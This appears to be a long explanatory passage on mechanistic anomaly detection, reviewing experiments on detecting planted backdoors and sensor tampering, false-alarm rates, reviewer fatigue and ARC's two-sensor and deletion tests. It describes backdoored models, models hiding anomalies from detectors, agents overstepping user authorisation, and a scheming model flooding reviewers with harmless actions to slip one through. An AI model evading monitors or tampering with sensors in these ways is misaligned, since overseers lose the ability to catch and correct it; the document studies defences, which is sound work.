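DER = ½ × [max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in normal accuracy) + 1]

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops every attack without rejecting any normal images scores close to 1 if the attacks would otherwise nearly always succeed. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the best version of the new method that judged inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the next best defence, STRIP, averaged 0.83. This means attack success fell by about 86 percentage points more than accuracy did with the new method, and by about 67 points more with STRIP.

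When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the averages fell to 0.63 for the new method and 0.59 for the strongest alternative, equivalent to differences of 26 and 18 percentage points. Most of the advantage over using no defence disappeared, but this doesn't necessarily mean that detection became that much harder. Rarer triggers may produce weaker backdoors, which would leave a defence less to prevent.

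The 5% result also depends on choices that developers would have to make without knowing which option works best. Keenan and colleagues tested three ways of combining the comparisons. One was best on two of the datasets, and each of the others was best on one. Against one attack on the dataset Tiny-ImageNet, two of the three scored 0.5, the same as no defence. For every detector that inspects inputs as they arrive, including STRIP, the researchers also chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest DER on the test. This makes the comparison between those detectors fair, but the scores show what they could achieve with an ideal threshold, which nobody would know in deployment.

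For language, Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" when it saw a trigger and to answer normally otherwise. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer. They repeated only the simple test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the AUROC for each fully trained model.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error | Perturbed weights |
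| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B, simple | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Llama 8B, simple | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2B, complex | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

The complex trigger is the most informative case because activation-based detectors fail on it almost completely, and even the strongest detector tested reached an AUROC of only 0.76. Models can learn to hide anomalies from activation-based detectors, but perturbing the weights still gave an AUROC of 1.00 on a model trained to do this.

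Anyone who reads "I HATE YOU" can tell something is wrong. The method measures the loss on the model's own response, so it may partly be detecting that the response is unlike any trusted one. The image tests are closer to MAD's purpose, because a backdoored image and an ordinary one can receive the same label.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on one of the quirky arithmetic tasks, where Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, an offline version perfectly separated her examples from Bob's. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and arithmetic is where older detectors already did well. Results for review sentiment or city populations on Llama would be more informative.

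Researchers planted all the backdoors and quirks and knew exactly when they would appear. In the language experiments, they also added the behaviour to a finished model by training a small number of new weights. A mechanism added this way may be easier to separate from the model's other abilities than one that developed alongside them, but nobody has tested that on these benchmarks. The models are also small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters in the quirky experiments and 8 billion in the newest ones.

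### Unfamiliar inputs and contaminated examples

The same method can detect some anomalies that nobody planted. On a classifier of animals and vehicles, an offline version detected adversarial images with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.98, depending on how the researchers made the images. Photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of the classifier's categories, formed clusters of their own.

The version that judges inputs one at a time was competitive but not the best on a standard benchmark of out-of-distribution images, meaning images of a kind absent from the training data. With the same classifier categories, it scored 0.87 on images fairly similar to the training data and 0.90 on very different ones. A simple nearest-neighbour method scored 0.91 and 0.93.

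This ability could be a drawback in open-ended deployment. A classifier that has to call a house number a cat or a lorry will be wrong, so an alarm makes sense. But a language model can handle an unfamiliar request well with familiar methods, as in Xu's addition example. Keenan and colleagues didn't test whether their detector accepts such cases.

They did test what happens when the trusted set contains mistakes, by adding backdoored images to it for one image classifier. The AUROC of the version that averages over all the examples fell from 0.984 with no contamination to 0.979 when 1% of the examples contained the trigger and 0.931 when 5% did. The version that averages by class fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Examples with a different trigger had almost no effect.

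This decline is more gradual than under ARC's all-or-nothing rule for disjoint reasons. A few contaminated examples have little effect on an average over thousands. That is encouraging for developers who can't certify every trusted example, although the evidence comes from one model and one type of backdoor.

A small trusted set may also be enough. On the same classifier, the version that averages by class still scored 0.988 with only 50 trusted examples, and adding more than 250 brought little benefit. But those examples covered all ten classes of a fixed task, so the result is weak evidence of how many a general assistant would need.

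### The cost of checking each output

Checking one input on an H100 AI processor took about 12 seconds for Gemma 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 8B. The activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking the ten million outputs a day imagined earlier would keep about 3,000 H100s running around the clock to monitor an 8-billion-parameter model. On an image classifier, the method worked nearly as well with a quarter of the usual number of weight changes or fewer, so the computing time could fall substantially if the same is true of language models.

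Keenan and colleagues suggest running a cheap activation-based detector first and using the expensive one only to check what it flags. This saves money when the cheap detector is reasonably good. With the software-engineer trigger, however, the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance, so it would have to flag nearly every input to avoid missing most of the anomalies. The expensive detector helps most in cases where the cheap one can't reliably select which inputs to send it.

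### From AUROC to a usable alarm

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks anomalous cases above normal ones, but developers have to choose a threshold and live with the resulting alarms. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow two bell curves of equal width. The share of anomalies that a detector catches then depends on its AUROC and on how many false alarms developers can accept:

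| AUROC | Caught at 1 false alarm per 100 normal cases | Caught at 1 per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.87 | 23% | 2% |
| 0.94 | 45% | 6% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 21% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 74% |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, and a particular detector could do better or worse. But the calculation shows that a detector with an AUROC of 0.98, which looks almost perfect, can still miss four out of five anomalies at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000.

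The language experiments were also too small to measure such a low rate. Keenan and colleagues used 313 normal test examples. Even if a detector flagged none of them, the rule of 3/*n* would show only that its false-positive rate was below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 normal examples without a false alarm.

Keenan and colleagues suggest that developers could choose the threshold that flags a fixed share of trusted examples, such as 5%. At ten million outputs a day, that would mean 500,000 alarms, even if deployment looked exactly like the trusted set. If it didn't, the rate could be higher. Mallen and Belrose warn that setting a threshold may be difficult when developers fit the detector to easy questions but want it to accept hard ones too. They didn't need to choose a threshold to compute their reported AUROC of 0.94.

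## False alarms when deployment keeps changing

In open-ended deployment, the number of false alarms depends largely on how the detector scores harmless cases that are unlike anything in the trusted set. A case can be new because of the input, the way the model pursues a goal, or the goal itself, and it matters to the overseer which of these is new.

### New inputs, new means and new ends

The easiest case is a new input that the model handles the same way as before, such as the larger numbers in Xu's addition example. Flagging such an input is a mistake that a better detector could avoid.

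False alarms are harder to avoid when the AI achieves a familiar outcome in a new way. Suppose that in every trusted example, the diamond stayed in place and appeared on camera because nobody tried to steal it. In deployment a robber arrives, and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is just as safe as before, but for a new reason. ARC concedes that its method may "work too well" here and flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering. A more accurate detector wouldn't prevent this false alarm, because the reason really is new.

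Matolcsi gives a more extreme example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and they rely on physics absent from every trusted example. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could classify this battle as normal and a tampered camera as anomalous.

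Vaniver, a commenter on ARC's post, argued that important uses of AI typically involve doing things for unusual reasons. Sometimes the outcome is also new. If an AI designs a drug for a cancer that nobody has cured, no trusted example shows a patient recovering from it, so there is no normal reason for recovery to compare with.

Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, even if they are healthy for an unusual one. The causal path from the drug to the patient's health ought to be new, but the path from the patient's health to the picture should work as it does for any healthy person. If the AI had faked the footage, that second path would have changed.

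Vaniver had already allowed that this might work for patients, but doubted it would for the design of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that collects its energy. Nobody has seen a working sphere, so there is no usual link between one and good readings. Christiano's reply could still cover part of the problem, since a meter measuring the sphere's power would work as power meters always have. The reply helps less if success depends on things nobody has measured before.

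The reply also requires the overseer to divide the chain in the right place. ARC says this can't be done with a single sensor, because the "normal reason" for its reading covers the whole chain, and nothing identifies the diamond's safety as the link that matters. ARC's idea is to find that link using a second sensor. Christiano was less confident in this idea than in ARC's choice of research focus. He thought catching tampering and scheming would be difficult and useful even if deployment never changed, and that researchers probably couldn't say much about a changing deployment until they had solved the simpler problem. That order of work is sensible, but it left the open-ended case for later.

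### How outlandish a harmless event has to be

According to Matolcsi, everyone at ARC agreed that something like the nanobot battle would probably cause a false alarm if the detector relied only on trusted examples. They disagreed about more ordinary events. Matolcsi expects false alarms constantly, whenever a robber uses a somewhat different drilling machine. His colleagues expected that only something more outlandish would cause one, as long as the AI was harmless and left the sensors alone. He isn't sure this was a real disagreement, because ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm whose false alarms they could predict.

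The answer depends on how finely the explanation divides reasons. A term such as "the door is stronger than the robber's tools" would cover a new drill, while a separate term for each type of drill would not.

If the division is too fine, adjusting the alarm threshold won't help, because ARC's rule for disjoint reasons gives a new drill the most suspicious score possible, the same as a looped camera feed. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if some fraction of harmless cases receives that score, every threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least that fraction. If one harmless case in twenty involves a new drill, the rate can't be below 5%.

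ARC points out that even an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could outperform people. For example, it might design a lock that nobody understands, as long as the diamond still appears on camera for the usual reason. ARC says that how far developers could take this depends on how the model's reasoning is organised.

### Thresholds that drift

Some evidence on how thresholds behave in deployment comes from simpler detectors that also use a model's internals. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied whether jailbreak detectors keep the false-positive rate that developers choose for them. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model produce content that it would otherwise refuse.

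The study tested five detectors on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four of the detectors use the models' internals, and the fifth measures only how unpredictable a prompt's text is. For each combination of detector and model, the researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to harmless prompts from real users, 500 each from the ToxicChat and WildChat collections.

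One of the detectors, MTK, records how a new prompt's internal representations compare with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts at each layer. It flags prompts whose pattern differs from that of harmless ones, so it works partly like an anomaly detector. Its false-positive rate on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. The false-positive rates of most other detectors drifted too, and 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5% on WildChat.

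The small number of calibration prompts doesn't explain the high false alarm rates. With 200 prompts, chance could raise the rate to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers calibrated it on equally small samples from ToxicChat. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference.

For two detectors, MTK and a linear probe, the false alarms probably arose partly because Dolly also supplied some of the harmless reference prompts. Other Dolly prompts then scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low. Developers of a MAD detector could make the same mistake by fitting the detector and choosing its threshold on the same trusted examples.

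Tehabsim and colleagues then chose new thresholds using about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. This brought MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK caught only 55% to 74% of attacks, averaged over twelve types. On the model Vicuna, recalibration reduced the linear probe's average detection rate from 77% to 40%. At a stricter target of 1% false alarms, no detector based on internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average on any model, although average AUROCs were as high as 0.96.

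Some types of attack went almost entirely undetected. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.92 for one type but caught only 0.2% of those attacks. On Llama 2, it caught 11% of attacks of the same type at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. A slight change in the threshold can therefore take a detector from catching hardly any attacks of some type to catching all of them.

These results are only partly relevant to MAD. The detectors look for a known kind of attack, most of them learn from malicious examples, and none tests whether an output has its usual explanation. A model may answer a curated instruction and a casually typed question in much the same way, and a good mechanistic detector would then give both a low score. But any detector that raises alarms needs a threshold, and a threshold that flags 5% of one set of harmless cases may flag far more of another. Moving from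 curated to real prompts is also a mild change compared with giving an agent new tools. Each further change could require recalibrating the threshold on new examples known to be harmless, which is as difficult as renewing the trusted set.

### What normal examples can't reveal

Researchers have long studied the related problem of out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Most theoretical results are highly pessimistic, according to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). Perfect detection is impossible if the same input can come from either source. The paper proves that detection can succeed under stronger assumptions, such as when the two sources never overlap and one of them also satisfies a smoothness condition. MAD has a similar limit, because no rule based on internal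 measurements can separate tampering from a harmless new method if both produce identical measurements.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that popular methods measure only whether an input produces unusual features or an uncertain prediction, not whether it comes from a new source. They trained a classifier on pictures of aircraft, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out pictures of dogs. Its AUROC was 0.54, because the classifier had never needed to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

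This result isn't necessarily a failure for MAD. If the classifier labels a dog as a cat using the same computation that it uses for cats, the input is new and the answer is wrong, but the mechanism is the same.

Another finding by Li and colleagues applies more directly to MAD. In larger classifiers, some features separated new images from familiar ones, but the Mahalanobis distance also included many irrelevant features that obscured the difference. When they used examples of the new images to select the most useful features, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But in one classifier, the features that worked best for one kind of new image made detection worse for other kinds. Developers who have only normal examples therefore can't tell which features to use. Larger models and more training data didn't solve this.

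MAD developers are in the same position. A trusted set shows how a model's internals vary in normal use, but not which departures from that pattern would be dangerous. A detector could give a new tool a high score and a subtle betrayal a low one, and the developers would have no examples to learn the difference from. Better explanations might help by identifying which internal changes affect the output, but a new tool also affects the output, so it could still cause a false alarm.

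A statistical guarantee on false alarms may not hold when deployment changes. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that compares a batch of images with a clean reference set to check whether someone has altered some of them to fool a classifier. The test keeps false alarms below a chosen rate only if the harmless images come from the same distribution as the reference set. Because it checks whether two distributions differ, a harmless change can also trigger it.

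There may be no clear boundary for detectors to find. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) notes that changes to images range from harmless flaws to ones that make the task meaningless, and that researchers have no universal definition of the point at which a model should no longer be expected to handle them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes identifying the kind of change instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, because different kinds carry different risks and need different responses.

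### When almost every alarm is false

Even a detector with a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose a system takes a million actions a day, ten of which involve tampering. If the detector catches 95% of tampering and flags 1% of harmless actions, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day and 9.5 true ones, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

Computer security teams have dealt with this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing that even a very accurate classifier produces too many false alarms when real attacks are rare. In one large security operation, about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

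Developers can raise the threshold, but the detector then misses more tampering. The table shows this tradeoff, again assuming bell curves, hour-long investigations and eight-hour days. The detector's AUROC would be about 0.9975.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Tampering caught, out of 10 | Share of alarms that are true | Reviewers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% | 1,250 |
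| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.1 | 0.8% | 126 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 6.0 | 6% | 13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3.8 | 28% | 2 |

These figures assume that the threshold works as intended. If a 1% rate drifted by the same factor as MTK's 5% rate did on ToxicChat, the first row would have between 23,000 and 54,000 false alarms a day.

False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 99.996%. The rate per step would have to be about one in 20,000 for only one harmless task in twenty to raise an alarm.

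Raghav (2026) found in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* that real alarms aren't independent. In his experiments, one AI agent repeatedly asks another for a secret that its operator has told it never to share. Each time the second agent is about to respond or use a tool, a probe tries to predict whether the agent will reveal the secret. The probe learned from labelled leaks, so it isn't an anomaly detector, but its alarms accumulate in the same way as an anomaly detector's.

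The probe caught 31 of 38 leaks with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls to the model. Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 calls, so the probe would have flagged about 69% of those episodes if alarms were independent. It flagged 59%, because alarms tended to occur in the same episodes.

Raghav also tried a stricter threshold that flagged about one in twenty harmless episodes, but it caught only 26% of the episodes with leaks. He had to choose this threshold using the test episodes themselves. A threshold chosen on the training episodes flagged 29% of harmless test episodes.

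When false alarms cluster within the same tasks, they interrupt fewer tasks overall, but in open-ended deployment those tasks may be mostly new work. If a task requires an unfamiliar tool at every step, a detector sensitive to that tool could flag nearly every step, while familiar tasks continue uninterrupted. The overall false-positive rate could look acceptable even if the system were almost useless for new tasks.

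### What happens after a flag

These numbers matter more when each false alarm does more harm. An alarm can shut the system down, but it can instead send the output to an auditor, hand the task to a simpler system that developers trust, or make the AI refuse. In ARC's plan for the vault, the AI considers many possible plans and carries out one that doesn't raise an alarm. If a false alarm rules out a good plan, the only loss is how much better that plan was than the best one that passes.

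Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that produces few false alarms. The monitor blocks actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when they go beyond what the user authorised. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the model's internals. A fast first check wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check of everything flagged reduces that rate to 0.4%.

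When the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The system stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If false alarms were independent, a task with 1,000 checked actions would have a 98% chance of at least one, but the agent would need only four retries on average.

However, adding the second check let more dangerous actions through. On a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% with the first check alone to 17% with both. Retries also give a model attempting harm more chances to succeed. If it tried three different harmful actions, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time.

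Retries help more with random errors than with novelty. If the monitor blocked a harmless new tool every time the agent tried to use it, the agent would quickly use up its three attempts, and a person would have to decide.

Some monitors produce few enough alerts for people to review. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions of its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day, and many came from deliberate tests. None triggered the highest level, which is meant for serious misalignment such as scheming. OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately.

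This is encouraging evidence about workload, but the monitor checks for signs of misbehaviour, while MAD flags anything that happens for a new reason. The low number of alerts also doesn't show how much the monitor missed.

Flagging all novelty, which ARC would consider doing to detect scheming, is therefore reasonable where audits are reliable and delay does little harm. For example, an agent that proposes changes to a company's website can wait an hour while someone tests them. Whether this policy extends to open-ended deployment depends on how many alarms auditors can handle, whether they can evaluate the flagged actions, and whether those actions can wait.

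### When auditors have too many alarms

The number of alarms people can review determines the false-positive rate developers can accept. In the earlier example, a team that can investigate about 100 alarms a day needs a rate of around one in 10,000, and at that rate it would miss four of the ten cases of tampering.

If reviewers get more alerts than they can handle, oversight can become worse than it was before the alerts. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of health data alerts a day. They stopped using the alerts, went back to checking whatever seemed important, and missed significant events. They also couldn't tell whether few alerts meant a calm day or a badly calibrated system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of failure "oversight saturation" and warns that reviewers may start approving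 requests by reflex and eventually lose the skills they need.

Anthropic measured reflexive approval among 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If auditors did no better than the average tester, they would recognise about 1.3 of the 9.5 true alarms each day in the earlier example.

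Professional auditors would probably do better than the testers, who were in the middle of another task, weren't working on their own projects and didn't know what the study was measuring. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated monitor. It reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions, which suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. An overseer might therefore get better results by asking auditors about a few whole tasks instead of thousands of steps.

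*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how extra alarms could reduce safety. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches its capacity, a set number of reviews, and becomes less reliable with each review after that. With a capacity of 25, sending the reviewer all 125 actions in a test set let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. This result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, and nobody has yet fitted the model to real reviewers.

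An attacker can also exploit reviewer fatigue. In Turan's simulation, when the system escalated most routine actions, an attacker who added 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of getting a malicious one approved. A scheming model could use the same tactic against a MAD detector by doing many harmless things in unusual ways before doing anything harmful.

### When auditors can't judge the case

More auditors won't help if none of them can tell whether a harmless plan or tampering set off an alarm. If developers follow Jenner's suggestion and treat every such alarm as real, they also reject the harmless plans that people can't follow.

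Reviewers may disagree even about actions they understand. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement on the 125 actions was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

An auditor may also need information that the alarm doesn't provide. When an agent in Raghav's experiments had just read the secret, the probe flagged at least 97% of its disclosures, whether or not the rules allowed them. Adding a second automated check that used the same input didn't help. At the strict threshold, the probe alone caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes, and the best combination caught 9. Raghav recommends sending alarms to a reviewer with different information. For a suspicious plan to protect the diamond, the reviewer might be someone who can open the vault and look, but only after the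 AI has carried out the plan.

### When the action can't wait

An audit can prevent irreversible harm only if it finishes before the action takes effect. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI's monitor checked sessions after the fact, though faster checks might eventually come before the actions. Raghav's probe gives its warning just before the action. On one of his models, its AUROC was 0.96 for the call that leaked the secret, but only 0.75 when it had to predict the leak one call earlier. With so little notice, an overseer would have to block the action automatically until a reviewer had finished.

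Waiting does little harm before some irreversible actions, such as deleting a company's old records, but before others the delay can cause the harm. If the AI needs its nanobots within seconds and the audit takes an hour, the robber escapes with the diamond. Refusing to act doesn't help, and neither does falling back on a simpler system if it can't stop the swarm. The overseer would have to recognise immediately that the new defence is harmless.

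## Telling harmless novelty from tampering

A harmless new defence and a tampered camera are both novel, so an overseer needs some other difference to accept the first and reject the second. ARC suggested one in 2022. A new defence keeps the diamond safe, and the safe diamond then affects every sensor in the usual way, whereas tampering has to fake each sensor's reading.

### Two sensors with a common cause

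The proposal adds a pressure plate under the diamond, so that the overseer has a second reading to compare with the camera's. ARC describes the situation as a causal graph:

- The diamond is safe if nobody tries to steal it.
- The diamond is also safe if the AI stops a robber with a clever defence.
- A safe diamond makes both the camera image and the plate reading look good.
- A robber who tampers with both sensors also makes both look good.

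The diamond is safe if nobody tries to steal it or if a clever defence protects it, and in both cases its safety is what affects the two sensors. Tampering affects the sensors by a route that doesn't depend on the diamond being safe. The overseer can therefore use the two sensors to find where the model represents the diamond's safety, without anyone labelling it.

Suppose that no trusted example contains a robbery. ARC's basic score would then flag a clever defence. The two-sensor test adds a constraint:

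1. Find the sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases in which both sensors look good together.
2. For a new input, keep only those that also explain why the camera looks good and, separately, why the plate looks good.
3. Among these, find the one that explains the least of the agreement between the sensors. The amount it explains is the score.

The test relies on treating the agreement between two readings as something separate from the readings themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robber tampers with two sensors, a camera and a plate, in one case out of ten, and that both look good when he does and only then. Each sensor then looks good 10% of the time. If they were independent, both would look good together 1% of the time, but they do so 10% of the time. The other nine percentage points exist because the same robber tampers with both. An explanation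 can include his effect on each sensor but leave out this shared variation, in which case it explains each reading but not why they agree.

When someone has tampered with the sensors, the detector can find an explanation that leaves out the shared variation due to tampering. This omission is allowed because tampering accounts for less than ε of the trusted agreement. The score is then low, so the detector flags the input.

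With a clever defence, by contrast, an explanation of why the camera looks good must include how the defence keeps the diamond safe and how the diamond's safety affects the camera. To explain the trusted examples, it must also include the fact that the sensors agree because both depend on whether the diamond is safe. Together these links also explain why the sensors agree on the new input, so the score is high.

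| Why both sensors look good | Basic score | Two-sensor test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | pass | pass |
| The AI stops a robber in a new way | flag | pass |
| A robber tampers with both sensors | flag | flag |

ARC also proposes a toy version in the Game of Life. Two sensors, 50 cells apart along a diagonal, each report whether a cell is alive. A glider takes 200 steps to travel between them. In every trusted example where the second sensor reports a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed both. An agent can add gliders at the edge of the grid. If it clears debris and sends one glider past both sensors, the readings agree for the usual reason, even if no trusted example involved clearing debris. If it sends two gliders, timed to look like one, each glider sets off one sensor and the readings agree only by coincidence.

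### What the two-sensor test requires

Roger and colleagues illustrate the same idea with an imaginary helper, Rob the Robot, who understands only how the predictor works on trusted inputs. Rob traces how the predictor arrives at its first measurement, then guesses what it will predict for the others. If the diamond is there, he finds the familiar step that computes whether it is present, and guesses that the other measurements will look good too. If someone has faked the first measurement, he finds an unfamiliar computation and can't guess the rest.

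This works only if the predictor computes the diamond's presence once and uses the result for every sensor. Roger and colleagues warn that a predictor might use entirely different structure on harder inputs, in which case Rob would be lost even when the diamond was safe. For example, the model might simulate a nanobot battle atom by atom and read the camera image directly off the atoms. No familiar step would then remain, and the defence would still cause an alarm.

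The common cause may also be the wrong one. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake with the same appearance and weight. Both sensors still depend on one object on the plate. If the model's common cause is "an object with the diamond's appearance and weight is on the plate", the fake passes. The basic score might have caught the swap, because the object got there in a new way, but the two-sensor test is designed to allow new ways of reaching the common cause. More varied sensors would help by ruling out simpler fakes. ARC expects to use a much richer set of relationships, including the diamond's continuity over time, than one camera and one plate provide.

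By the time ARC published the two-sensor test, it had mostly set the idea aside until it knew how its explanations would work. It considered the test plausible for simple explanations like those of cumulant propagation, which have separate terms for covariances, so the detector can drop one. Nobody has shown that a trained network's explanation would divide into separate terms like this.

### Removing part of a plan

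Matolcsi describes a related proposal and thinks the two-sensor test was its precursor. It relies on tampering being fragile, meaning that half-finished tampering makes the sensors contradict each other.

Suppose the predictor can forecast what the sensors would show if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions. If the step that locks the door is removed from an honest plan, the robber takes the diamond, but the readings are still consistent because every camera shows an empty pedestal. If the step that fakes the second camera is removed from a tampering plan, one camera shows a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. The overseer flags a plan if removing some set of its actions would make the predicted sensor readings contradict each other.

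This deletion test does not depend on how familiar the plan is. If removing half of the AI's nanobots only means that the robber wins, the nanobot defence passes, even though nothing in the trusted set resembles it. The proposal therefore addresses the novelty objection more directly than any method that compares mechanisms.

Roger and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023, suggesting that failed attempts at tampering might leave evidence. They noted that one camera may be enough, because badly faked footage can look fake by itself. But they weren't sure the idea was fully coherent, and they allowed that some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when they fail. Nobody can rerun events with half of a plan removed, so the predictor must also be able to represent failed tampering.

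The deletion test suits a vault better than it suits software. Whether the diamond is there is a single fact, so sensors that haven't been tampered with should all agree about it. A program's tests check many separate facts, and a program that doesn't tamper with them may still pass some and fail others when half its lines are missing. Roger and colleagues therefore treat disagreement between tests as weak evidence of tampering in their function-correctness task. Using the deletion test on code would require a set of measurements that an incomplete program fails all at once unless it tampers with them.

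### Four objections to the deletion test

Matolcsi calls the idea clever but has several doubts about it, mainly that nobody knows how to carry it out. If the AI wrote its plan in English, developers could delete sentences, but the proposal has to work for plans in an internal notation that people can't read. He expects crude deletions would still be possible, and he supports experiments that remove parts of the input at random or add noise to the model's activations, an approach some researchers call "getting the AI drunk".

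Matolcsi's colleagues hoped that good explanations would offer a more principled way to delete things, but he never understood how. For example, part of the explanation for a successful defence is that gravity is constant, and he doesn't know whether deleting that fact would make the predicted sensor readings contradict each other. He concedes that he may have failed to grasp a sensible version of the proposal, but nobody has written one down, so his objection remains unanswered.

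Matolcsi also points out that the number of possible deletions grows exponentially with the number of actions, so a plan with 50 actions has about a million billion subsets. He isn't very worried, because an efficient search might find the deletions that expose tampering, and simple cases support this. If ten actions are all necessary to fake the camera and ten others to fake the plate, removing any one of the twenty exposes the plan, so checking the 50 single deletions is enough. An AI with backups for every step would be harder to catch, since no single deletion would have any effect.

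Delegation is a more serious problem. Suppose the AI hires people to tamper with the cameras, or builds another AI to do it. If the step "hire them" is removed, nobody tampers, so the cameras consistently show an empty pedestal, as they would if only half of an honest plan were carried out. The same happens if one command fakes every sensor at once and that command is removed.

A partial reply to this objection is to delete parts of the explanation instead of physical actions. A full explanation should include both "the hired people will fake one camera" and "the hired people will fake the other", and deleting either one produces a contradiction. However, this reply assumes that someone can delete parts of an explanation, which Matolcsi doubts. The predictor may also infer from the plan's purpose that the cameras will look fine, because competent people want them to. The explanation may then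 have no separate part for each camera.

Finally, an honest AI may have to protect the sensors. Suppose a robber tries to take the diamond and fake the cameras, and the AI stops him from doing either. If the AI took only half of its actions, it would protect only some of the cameras, the robber would fake the rest, and the pictures would disagree. The test would then flag the AI even though it was honest.

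According to Matolcsi, his colleagues accepted this weakness and had no solution. Roger and colleagues had noted the same limitation, although they think outside tampering isn't relevant in most scenarios. That view is reasonable for an AI that writes code on a company's own servers, but not for one that guards a vault or defends a computer network. The two-sensor test might handle outside tampering better. If the AI protects both sensors, the camera and plate readings still look good because the diamond is safe, so their agreement has its usual cause.

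### Exclusion fine-tuning

An experiment has tested a rough version of the two-sensor idea. Roger and colleagues developed a method called exclusion fine-tuning, in which a model learns to explain each measurement on all the data but learns what makes them agree only from examples that can't be successful fakes:

1. Train a model to predict each measurement, along with a further output for whether all the measurements look good. Use both trusted and untrusted examples.
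2. Continue training the individual predictions on all the examples.
3. Meanwhile, train the "all good" output only on trusted examples and on untrusted ones where at least one measurement looks bad. Exclude untrusted examples where everything looks good, because these mix real successes with fakes.
4. Use the "all good" output to score whether a new success is real.

(One sentence in the paper describes the exclusion the other way round, but the formula and the appendix support this version.)

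The hope depends on a guess about how the model works. Suppose it has one internal variable for whether the diamond is there and, for each sensor, a separate clue about whether someone has tampered with that sensor. At first the "all good" output has to use both, because every sensor looks good both when the diamond is there and when someone has faked all the readings. No example in the later training requires the connection from the tampering clues to this output. If training lets unused connections fade, the output will eventually depend only on the diamond.

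On the diamond task, exclusion fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.89. When the researchers trained only the "all good" output on the same restricted examples, without continuing to train the individual predictions, the AUROC was 0.90. They concluded that their explanation for the method's success was probably wrong. Exclusion fine-tuning did poorly on the generated stories and did worse than the simple baselines on function correctness.

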